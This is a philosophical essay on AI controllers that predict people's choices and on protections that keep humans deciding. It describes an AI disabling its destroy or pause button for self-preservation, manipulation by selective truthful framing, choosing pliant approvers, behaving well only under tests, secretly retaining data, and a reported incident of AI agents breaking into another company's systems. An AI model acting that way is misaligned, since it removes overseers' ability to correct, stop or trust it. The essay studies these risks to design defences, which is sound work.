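A personalised model could come closer to Ana's reasons by finding, for example, an email she wrote after visiting a relative in intensive care, saying that she would never want to live that way. Her family could then read the email and judge how far it applies to her present condition. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if such evidence exists, people can examine it without the model. This seems right for one clear email, but less convincing for ten thousand messages, in which a family might never find the relevant passage.

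Earp and colleagues also argue that critics hold the machine to a higher standard than they hold people. If Ana's brother correctly reported what she told him last month, few would accuse him of disrespect for not understanding her reasons. This is a good answer to the demand that the model understand her reasons, but the brother is passing on a decision Ana made, whereas the model may be working out one she never made.

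If Ana signs an advance directive, doctors should follow it partly because she signed it. A prediction that she would have signed gives them evidence of what she wanted, but no instruction from her. Diaz Milian (2025) responds to the ethicist Marco Annoni's criticism that the personalised predictor reduces decision-making to a patient's presumed preferences, and proposes a living will prepared with the predictor's help. While she was still able to decide, Ana could read the predictions, correct them and approve the result, which would then carry her authority.

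She could also authorise a predictor without seeing each answer, much as she might appoint her brother to decide for her, or she could forbid its use. Earp and colleagues report an objection from the philosopher Jakob Mainz that people may care how others infer their preferences, as well as which treatments they get. Someone might hate a hospital reading her old social media posts, for example. Making the predictor voluntary answers this objection for anyone the hospital asks in time.

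For a patient who left no instructions, the alternative to the predictor is somebody else's guess. If the predictor is more accurate than her relatives, using it may respect her better than relying on them, because she is more likely to get the treatment she wanted. It doesn't deprive her of a choice, since her injury already prevents her from deciding. She may still have wanted her family to decide, though Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients prioritized family involvement when told that relatives often don't know what patients want.

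In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of using predictors, but a common view was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. The other five would not use a predictor, because they based decisions on the patient's best interests.

A correct prediction can also reflect the conditions under which people chose. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of cultural differences and historical mistrust. A woman might refuse such an order because she fears that doctors would then neglect her. The predictor could correctly predict her refusal without showing what she would want in a hospital she trusted.

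### When the controller could have asked

The case for predicting an unconscious patient's wishes doesn't extend to Ana when she is awake, because the prediction then replaces her own decision rather than a relative's guess. To isolate what she loses, suppose the system accepts a job for her without asking. She would have accepted it herself, and she likes it and works at it exactly as if she had.

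If the system accepts a job for Ana because it correctly predicts that she would, her life still reflects her values. It would have declined if she would have, so the result depends on what she wants. But people may also care about shaping their lives through their own decisions, and Ana did not make this one. Similarly, suppose a system works out, word for word, the novel that Ana would have written over the next three years, and prints it. The book has her humour and obsessions, but she did not write it.

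Most decisions are less personal than writing a novel. Ana loses hardly any authorship if the system orders her usual lunch. She can also hand over decisions and remain an author, as an architect does when she lets an assistant choose the door handles. Authorship is therefore a strong reason to ask Ana about the choices that shape her life, unless she has agreed to leave them to the system, but a much weaker reason to ask her about everything else.

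### Consent that nobody gave

Suppose that while Ana is under anaesthetic for knee surgery, the surgeon notices a harmless mole and removes it. He correctly predicts that she would have agreed, but he could have waited an hour and asked her.

Philosophers disagree about what consent is. Heidi Hurd treats it as a state of mind, roughly an intention to let the other person act. Tom Dougherty argues that it requires an act of communication, such as saying yes. On Dougherty's view, Ana plainly did not consent to the removal of the mole. She did not consent on Hurd's view either, because she had never thought about the mole and so had no intention to let anyone remove it. A prediction that she would form that intention does not mean she had it.

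Sometimes a person has made a choice but not expressed it. If Ana has privately decided to let her neighbour borrow her car, and he knows this because he can read her mind perfectly, he has her consent on Hurd's view but not on Dougherty's. If Hurd is right, a controller that could read minds might not need spoken consent, but it would still have to wait for Ana to decide.

One practical reason to insist on an act of consent is that a signature gives everybody the same evidence and stops surgeons from claiming agreement whenever that suits them. This reason would weaken if predictions became reliable and everyone had good grounds to trust them. Another reason is that by saying yes, Ana gives the surgeon a permission he did not have before. If he could get that permission by predicting her answer, she could no longer control when he had it or withhold it while she thought.

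Doctors act without consent in emergencies, when waiting could kill the patient. Predicted consent is then the best available substitute, and it helps to justify treatment only because the doctors cannot ask. It is still a prediction and not permission, so a surgeon whose patient is awake cannot rely on it.

### Frankfurt's stand-by controller

Responsibility for an action also seems to depend on who decided. Suppose the system correctly predicts that Ana would cheat on her taxes, and files the false return for her without her knowledge. She has a dishonest character, but she has not cheated. If it predicts that she would give 500 to a charity and takes the money from her account, she has not been generous. The tax return and the donation are the same as if she had chosen them, but she deserves neither the blame nor the credit.

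In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a controller that predicts but leaves the decision in place. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. Black is an excellent judge of what Jones will decide. If he sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, he will make sure that Jones decides on, and does, what Black wants. Jones decides on that action for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes.

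Frankfurt argued against the principle that a person is responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have prevented it. But Black's presence made no difference to what happened, so Jones seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black. If he is, the principle is false.

Critics question how Black knows what Jones is about to do. He needs some earlier sign, such as a blush. If the sign guarantees Jones's decision, then earlier events determine that decision, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise at the last moment, so the example doesn't remove his alternatives. Philosophers have proposed versions meant to avoid this dilemma, but they disagree about whether any of them succeeds.

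The case is useful for thinking about Ana's situation even if that dispute remains open. If Frankfurt is right, responsibility depends on what actually led to the action, and a correct prediction by itself does not reduce it. Ana is then as responsible as before if a controller predicts her decision and lets her make it, but she is no longer responsible if the controller carries out the decision for her, even though the result is identical.

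Jones is responsible, but it would be odd to call him free to refuse, because Black has closed every option except the one Jones took. A controller could treat Ana in the same way for years. Suppose that it wants her to stay in her present trade, and that she would choose to do so in 97 of the next 100 decisions about work. If it intervenes only in the other three, she makes the 97 choices herself and is responsible for them, but the controller still controls the outcome of all 100. Better prediction makes this control harder to notice, because the controller can leave her alone whenever it foresees that she will comply. According to theories of freedom as non-domination, the power to intervene is objectionable even when the controller never uses it.

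Frankfurt's case shows that Ana can be the author of her decisions, and responsible for them, without being free to do otherwise, although people often defend all three together. Evidence that she made her own decisions therefore does not show that a controller would have let her make different ones.

### Becoming someone by choosing

Mill thought that people develop judgement by choosing, as they develop muscles by using them. Two recent papers apply similar ideas to AI. *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps* (Rini, 2023) argues that chatbots designed to do whatever people want could gradually weaken people's ability to govern themselves by reasoning. *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy* (Daus, 2025) argues that thinking about death helps people work out which of their preferences matter most. If a machine takes over end-of-life decisions, patients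 and their relatives may do less of this thinking, even if the machine predicts the patients' preferences more accurately.

Both papers offer philosophical arguments, not measurements of how people change. The effects they describe also matter partly for instrumental reasons. A controller that wanted Ana to judge well could let her practise on a few decisions, or on realistic exercises, and make the rest of her decisions itself.

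Exercises cannot develop every trait, because some traits consist partly in having made certain choices. Suppose a friend of Ana's falls ill, and she would turn down the job to look after him. If the system turns it down for her and tells her that the offer lapsed, she still stays and looks after him, but she has not given anything up for him. The system has taken away her chance to act on her disposition to be a loyal friend.

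A choice can also settle what somebody wants. Ana may be unable to rank interesting work against living near her friends. The system might predict, from the order in which she reads her messages, that she would take the job, but she doesn't prefer it until she decides. If the system accepts the job for her, it doesn't satisfy a preference she already had, because she would have formed one by deciding. This is a problem even for people who care only about satisfying preferences, and it is likely to arise in the hardest decisions.

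### Whether anything of value is missing

Someone might accept all these distinctions and deny that they matter. On this view, what is good for Ana depends on how her life goes and how she experiences it. If the job, the friendships and the feelings are the same, it makes no difference whether she or the system accepted the offer. People value making their own decisions because others usually decide badly for them, and they still care out of habit when they imagine a case where the decision is perfect.

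This view is plausible for a choice like lunch, and it is right that not every intuition is evidence of a separate value. But it applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because making a decision is itself an experience. If the system accepts the job for Ana, she never spends an evening weighing it up and never feels the pleasure or worry of having chosen. To give her the same experiences, the controller would have to either let her deliberate and decide, in which case it has not replaced her choice, or give her a false memory of having done so.

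In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people would plug into an "experience machine" that gave them any experiences they liked. He expected them to refuse because they want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. But people may refuse simply because they prefer the life they know. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine, many chose to stay. Nozick's thought experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that people want to actually do things.

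A person who thinks that well-being consists in getting what one wants can give a more moderate answer. If Ana wants to make her own decisions, the controller frustrates that want whenever it decides for her, however well it predicts her other wants. Many people seem to want this. Participants in the experiment by Bartling and colleagues, for example, gave up money to keep a decision. But on this view Ana's choosing matters only because she wants to choose, so the controller would have no such reason to let a neighbour choose if he didn't care about it. It would also lose this reason in Ana's case if it persuaded her to stop caring.

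If I take my neighbour's car without asking and return it with a full tank, the results are the same as if he had lent it to me. Neither side can therefore win the argument by pointing to a difference in results. They still disagree about whether I wronged him without doing any damage or didn't wrong him at all.

### Why the remaining objection is a final reason

If authorship, consent, responsibility or character matters in these cases, the controller has a final reason to let Ana decide. That reason doesn't depend on the results of her decision, so it stays the same even when prediction becomes perfect.

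We can see its effect by adding it to the calculation for Ana's job. Let *v* be the value that a controller places on her making the decision herself, in the same units as before. If she never errs, and her effort doesn't depend on who decides, the gain from asking is

20(1 − *p*) + *v* − 0.5.

With *v* at zero, the system stops asking when *p* reaches 0.975. With *v* at 0.3, it stops at 0.99. If *v* is above 0.5, it asks no matter how certain it is. Better information about Ana raises *p* but does not determine *v*, because the system could know everything she would choose and feel and still place no value on her choosing.

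Some people would reject using a number here. They think Ana has a right to decide, and that the controller may not trade this right against an inconvenience of 0.5. In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) defends such a view, based on Kant's ethics. She imagines a patient who refuses a treatment she needs, because she fears the pain. An AI built to satisfy preferences might help her overcome the fear, but it would value her eventual agreement only as a means to her overall good. Wright thinks the AI should first respect the patient's will, and then help her with the fear.

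A Kantian would add that respect for persons binds every rational agent, including one that rejects it. If so, an indifferent controller wrongs Ana when it decides for her, and she has grounds for complaint. But a final reason to let her choose changes what the controller does only if the controller accepts it. Wright herself holds that machines act on whatever best satisfies the measures in their programming, so respect for Ana would have to be among those measures before it could affect her life.

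A controller might care a great deal about Ana's health, income and happiness, and understand all of these better than she does. But if it thinks her good consists entirely of such things, it will regard a correct prediction as a perfect substitute for her choice, and will have no reason of its own to ask her.

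## Choosing protections that do not depend on the controller's ignorance

If a controller doesn't value Ana making her own decisions, better prediction may leave it with no reason to ask her. People who want her to go on deciding could give the controller different goals, build deference into it, keep enough power to overrule it, or limit what it can learn about her. We can compare these protections by supposing that the controller already predicts her almost perfectly. Each protection then depends on some other condition, and people need a way to notice if that condition fails.

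### A goal of increasing people's power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI that aims only to give people power, meaning the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The AI does not try to find out which goals people actually have. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) presents a later version of the theory and derives much of its measure of power from a list of axioms.

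For each goal *g* that a person might have, the AI estimates *C*(*g*), the probability that she would attain it if she had it, reduced a little for any delay. Her power, in bits, is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ,

where ζ is greater than 1 and Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. If she can attain any one of *k* goals for certain, her power is log₂ *k*. Ana therefore has 1 bit if she can accept or decline the job, and 0 bits if the system has already settled the matter. Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. If she could choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible results between them, the sum would be 4 × (½)² = 1, which is also 0 bits.

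The measure counts every possible goal equally, however unlikely Ana is to have it. So even if the system is certain that she will accept the job, taking away her option to decline lowers her power from 1 bit to 0. Jones in Frankfurt's example also has 0 bits of power, because he can attain only one outcome, even though Black never interferes with him.

Better prediction can make this AI more useful, because it relies on predicting how Ana would act under each goal she might have. Heitzig and Potham show, for example, that it would sometimes ask her to confirm an order. Suppose she gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay takes 1% off the value of getting what she wants. If the AI obeys her first order, its estimate of her success is 0.89. If it waits for one confirmation, and starts again when she contradicts herself, the estimate rises to 0.96. A second confirmation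 would lower the estimate slightly, so the AI asks for only one. In the off-switch game, a person's mistakes gave the robot less reason to defer to her, but here they give the AI a reason to check what she wants.

The 2025 paper includes a small test in which a simulated person stands behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although nobody had told it where the person wanted to go. The goal can therefore produce helpful behaviour in a very simple world. But opening the door was also the obvious way to help, so the test gives little evidence about harder cases.

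The AI also has to weigh one person's power against another's. It adds up 2^(−ξ*I*) over everyone and prefers a smaller total. A higher ξ gives the least powerful more protection. The 2025 paper sets ξ at 1, which prevents the AI from taking away Ana's last yes-or-no choice to give one neighbour more options, however many he would gain. But two neighbours can outweigh her. If all three start with two options each, the total is 3 × ½ = 1.5. If Ana loses her choice and the neighbours get five options each, the total falls to 1 + 2 × ⅕ = 1.4, so the AI prefers this outcome. To protect her last choice against any gain to a million other people, ξ would have to be about 20. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such a strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it as a way to guarantee each person some minimal rights.

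### Having power in form only

The result of counting goals depends on which goals are listed. Suppose Ana can decide whether to take the job and which of two flats to live in, which gives her four outcomes and 2 bits. The system then takes over the job decision and offers her twenty nearly identical flats. If each flat counts as a separate goal, her power has risen to 4.3 bits, although she has lost the only decision she cared about. If all the flats count as one goal, her power has fallen to zero.

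Heitzig and Potham require only that the list cover every possible state of the world. They warn that a convenient choice of goals, or a convenient model of how people behave, could lead to "wishful thinking". A system might count Ana as able to reverse its decisions because it has given her an appeals form, even though she can't understand it.

The controller can also change what Ana wants without changing the measure. If it persuades her that she would hate living anywhere else but leaves her free to move, she has as many attainable outcomes as before. Heitzig and Potham expect that their AI might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour if those beliefs helped people coordinate.

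One change that would make the AI more helpful would also weaken the protection. The 2026 paper suggests that the AI could weight each possible goal by how likely the person is to have it. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that Ana wants the job. Removing her option to decline would then lower her score by log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.01 bits, instead of 1 bit. If the AI were completely certain, removing the option would not lower her score at all. The AI's own goal protects her from accurate prediction only if the AI keeps counting goals it does not expect her to have.

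The AI's usefulness also gives it a reason to stop people from removing it, and the more it did for them, the stronger that reason would be. In an example from Heitzig and Potham, a robot has one button that pauses it and another that destroys it. They find that the robot usually disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, but may disable that too if people depend heavily on the robot or would press the button too often.

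*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* proposes a related goal. An AI would calculate a person's agency over a set of future goals separately from the reward it expects to produce, and would subtract a penalty for each goal that its action made unreachable. Designers could make the penalty so large that no reward could outweigh it. But nearly every important decision rules something out. If Ana takes the job, she can no longer spend next year in her old city, so an unlimited penalty might prevent the move even when she wants it. With a smaller penalty, a large enough reward could still outweigh the loss of an option. The full proposal also counts only goals aimed at a person's well-being, so someone has to decide which goals qualify.

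One objection is that an AI which had learned human values would protect agency anyway. An author replied that those values are too flexible for that to be safe, and that agency has to take priority rather than be weighed against other values in the usual way. The reply is persuasive if a controller can change what people value. But the proposal would also have AI systems, not people, judge whether agency is safe, because people can feel in control when they are not. For the same reason, people might not notice if the AI judged wrongly.

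An outside organisation could look for such failures by asking people to do what the controller does not expect. Suppose the controller estimates that 95% of people in Ana's position could leave the city if they wanted to. The organisation could pay 100 of them to try. If only 60 succeeded, many of the options the controller had counted would not exist. This test would not detect changes in what people want. To detect those, the organisation would have to compare them with people the controller had left alone.

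### Deference that ignores confidence

Nayebi proposes a system that defers even when it has no doubt about what a person wants. It gives each possible action five scores:

- deference, which is +1 if it waits for the person's approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off;
- access to the off switch, which falls if an action changes the chance that the switch will work;
- truthfulness, which is +1 if all its messages are true and −1 otherwise;
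- low impact, which falls if an action changes how well various other goals could be attained;
- usefulness for its task.

The system multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The weights have to be far enough apart that no gain in usefulness can make up for acting without approval. For Ana's job offer, suppose usefulness lies between −20 and 20 and has a weight of 1. Weights of 83 for deference, 60 for the switch, 42 for truthfulness and 41 for low impact would satisfy Nayebi's conditions. If the system accepts the job without asking, it loses 2 × 83 = 166 points for deference. It could gain at most 84 for truthfulness, 41 for low impact and 40 for usefulness, for a total of 165. Waiting already earns the highest score for access to the switch, so acting gains nothing there. The system therefore asks Ana whether its confidence is 60% or 100%.

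Nayebi proves that in a single round, a system that maximises this total will always wait for approval, keep the switch working and tell the truth. The proof holds however rational the person is and whoever has which information, so it avoids Garber's result that a better-informed person may get less say. Nayebi needs two more assumptions to show that people also benefit on average. The person must stop the system whenever she expects its action to leave her worse off than a shutdown would, and shutting the system down must not be harmful on average. Without such assumptions, a system could defer perfectly and still make people worse off.

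The guarantee is much weaker for a system that learns its scores from data and acts repeatedly. Nayebi's abstract describes the learning error as an average, but the theorems limit the largest error in any situation. A system could have a small average error and still misjudge what counts as approval in the one unusual case that matters. The conditions for several rounds can all hold only if the system gives each round less than a tenth of the weight of the round before, which a controller that plans years of someone's life would not do. Even when these conditions hold, if there is any error, the limit on the chance of failure grows more than tenfold with every added round.

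Asking Ana about everything would also burden her. If she makes 1,000 decisions in a year and loses 0.5 each time she is asked, she loses 500 in total. She could give standing approval for her lunches, but the system would then have to judge which decisions her approval covers. It would also follow her mistaken choices, including those it could predict.

An almost perfect predictor could satisfy these rules and still get its way. It may tell Ana only true things but know which of them would make her agree. If she hears about the salary and the sea view before anyone mentions the long hours, she may approve a job she would otherwise have refused. A very high approval rate could therefore reflect good proposals or skilful presentation. People could check by having somebody else choose which facts to present for a random sample of proposals. If refusals rose from 1% to 15% in that sample, it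 would mean that the system's presentation had been preventing many refusals.

No general method can prove once and for all whether an arbitrary system will ever break the rules. Nayebi argues that, for any computer program, someone could build a system that misbehaves if and only if the program eventually stops. A general method for predicting misbehaviour would therefore show whether any given program stops, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no method can do this for every program. An inspector can still check a limited number of steps efficiently, but people would need to repeat the inspection, particularly after anyone modified the system.

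The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a narrower protection that also does not depend on the system being uncertain. He would train it to have *incomplete preferences*, so that it has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one. An indifferent system would start to prefer the late shutdown if that option were made slightly better, but this system would still have no preference. Thornley argues that it would therefore not give anything up to avoid being shut down. Whether training can reliably produce such preferences in a very capable system is an open question. Even if it can, the system would let people stop it but would have no particular reason to ask Ana about her job.

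### Power that people keep

The proposals so far depend on what the controller wants, whereas theories of freedom as *non-domination* concern what it could do. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies the best-known of these theories, the philosopher Philip Pettit's, to superintelligent AI. According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to follow the interests of those affected, as they themselves judge them. A law can therefore restrict people without dominating them, provided they can effectively contest it.

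Sparrow argues that an AI with overwhelming power would dominate people even if it interfered only for their benefit. Like the subjects of a benevolent dictator, they would be free only for as long as it allowed. He expects they would spend their lives trying to please the AI, as pets do with their owners, whereas citizens of a republic can look each other in the eye. He concludes that if AI research might lead to superintelligence, people should reconsider doing it.

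Sparrow also thinks that an AI certain never to want to harm people would still dominate them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. Only an AI that could not act against people's interests would leave them free, and he doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence. Making its goals permanent would also make any mistakes in them permanent. By Sparrow's standard, Nayebi's ranking of scores is not enough, since only the ranking would stop the controller from acting against people's interests.

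This may demand too much. The army of a stable democracy could probably overthrow the government, but few people would say that the generals own the citizens. A coup would need the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, who might refuse, and courts and voters have power of their own. A defender of non-domination could accept a powerful AI that faced similar obstacles. They would then disagree with Sparrow about whether people could set up any obstacle that would hold back something much more intelligent than themselves.

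Sparrow's objection does not depend on the AI being ignorant, so it still applies to an AI that predicts people accurately. But accurate prediction can reduce people's power to resist. For example, a controller that foresees a protest can hinder it by arranging for the protesters to be busy that day.

One reply is that a benevolent controller might do more good than the powers it displaces. Ana already lives under powers she does not control, such as her landlord and her employer. A controller that protected her from a bullying manager and cured her illnesses could leave her with more real choices than she has now. Sparrow admits that in some circumstances people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks the benefits would need to be spectacular. The reply is a good one against anyone who thinks freedom outweighs every other benefit. But it does not show that Ana would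 be free, and it assumes that the controller stays benevolent. If its goals had a 1% chance of going wrong each year, the chance of that happening within fifty years would be about 39%. People could limit the damage if they were still able to remove the controller.

People would have to use this power from time to time to find out whether they still have it, for example by switching the controller off for a week. Asking them whether they feel free would be less informative, because a good predictor could make them comfortable without giving them any power.

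Unlike sampled choices, a legal right would let Ana reopen a decision when the controller saw no reason to ask her. The right protects her only if a court can force the controller to comply and can get the facts from another source. Courts still have power over the companies that build AI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 alleged incidents of lost control, including one in which its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

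Dividing control means giving several people or organisations the power to block a decision. Suppose five officials can approve a controller's more serious actions, and each would wrongly approve a bad one 20% of the time, independently of the others. If someone draws the official by lot, a bad action gets through 20% of the time. If the controller may choose whom to ask, and can predict their answers, it gets approval whenever at least one would agree. That happens

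1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

of the time, and the officials who would have refused never hear of it. Drawing the official by lot protects people even against a perfect predictor of officials, provided the controller cannot influence the draw or repeat it. Requiring all five to agree would protect them better still, but would also block more good actions.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Recent experience with AI companies shows how hard it can be to give outsiders a real check, even on a human organisation. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House document that included a commitment to independent auditors.

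Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, which would partly answer the criticism.

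OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They have substantial access, including some unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, depending on the assessor, but much less than an employee has. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

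The assignments are also short and narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. METR's first assessment covers one training run, and Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi welcomes the pilots in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

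OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information from their reports, but Apollo says OpenAI cannot demand this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This is a useful safeguard because readers will at least know that something is missing.

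Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed described the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, so later agreements could be stronger. So far, the assessors have better information than most outsiders have had, but they depend on OpenAI for access and have no announced power to stop anything.

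In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to learn from a test how a model will behave in other settings. It would be even harder with a controller that could predict its evaluators, because it could behave well whenever it expected a test. Evaluators could respond by examining records of ordinary use and choosing cases at random after the fact. If the controller behaved well in announced tests but worse in those records, people would know that the tests had failed.

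### Limiting what the controller can learn

People could also forbid a controller from building a detailed model of Ana, or restrict the data it may use. Unlike the other protections, these rules depend on the controller's ignorance, so they stop working if it learns what it was not supposed to know.

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* holds that the ability to predict a person already reduces that person's power. By Heitzig and Potham's measure, Ana loses power only when somebody uses the prediction to close off outcomes. Their account seems more precise, but good predictions make this easier to do and harder to notice, because they let a controller choose which fact will persuade her, which official will cooperate or when to interfere. Limits on personal models are therefore most useful as a support for other protections.

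How much help people would lose depends on whether they can still answer questions. Suppose a rule restricts the system to group forecasts, which give a 90% chance that Ana would welcome the job. If the system can reach her, asking has an expected value of 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, compared with 9 if it could already predict her answer with certainty. She therefore loses only 0.5 under the rule. If nobody can reach her before the offer lapses, the restricted system's expected value is 7, so she loses 2. The loss would be greatest for people who cannot speak for themselves, such as unconscious patients whose personal records might show what treatment they would want.

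Enforcement is difficult because Ana does not control much of the relevant information. Her friends' messages describe her plans, and if 98 in 100 people like her would accept the job, the controller can predict her choice while knowing little else about her. It could also secretly keep a copy of a model it had promised to delete. New sources of data, such as brain recordings, would need new rules. Researchers have already recorded a million neurons at once in mice, and according to the proposal, useful decoding of human decisions from brain activity may be only years away.

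Ana could test the rule by planting a false detail. She might write in a private diary that she wants to learn Portuguese, then see whether the system starts recommending jobs in Lisbon. If it does, it has probably read the diary. But if it doesn't, she has learned much less, because a controller that suspected a test could use the diary in ways she wouldn't notice.

A rule with smaller drawbacks would let Ana keep the model on a computer she controls and have it answer only the questions she allows, such as whether she would like a particular film. She would keep much of the help, and the controller could not use the model to test ways of persuading her. This works only if she can secure her computer against the controller.

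### What has to be in place first

People have to put protections that a controller might resist in place before it can resist them. While they can still enforce their decisions, they need a working method for removing the controller and the electricity, money and legal authority to use that method. They also have to establish early that the controller will accept correction, because a system that already has other goals may refuse to give them up in order to defer to people, for the same reason that Yudkowsky expects a learning system to defend itself before it has finished learning.

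If designers gave a controller Heitzig and Potham's goal of empowering people and only later tried to add a way to destroy the controller, it might stop them for people's own good. Designers therefore have to build in the power to remove the controller first, and rank that power above the goal of empowering people.

Records of how people live without the controller also have to be made before it starts managing them. Once it has managed everybody for ten years, nobody can observe what they would have wanted otherwise. Limits on collecting personal data have to come first too, because a controller may keep what it has learned even after a new law requires it to delete everything.

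Other details can be settled later if the controller really does accept correction. People could then change which decisions need Ana's approval, how many options she gets, how strongly the controller protects the least powerful, and which goals it counts. They will probably have to, since nobody can foresee every way a controller might offer many options but no real choice, as with the twenty identical flats. Evaluators' methods can also improve with experience, but their right to enter, see the records and publish what they find should be settled early. OpenAI's assessors had to negotiate their access with the company they were assessing, and a controller that no longer needed anyone's approval would have even less reason to grant it.
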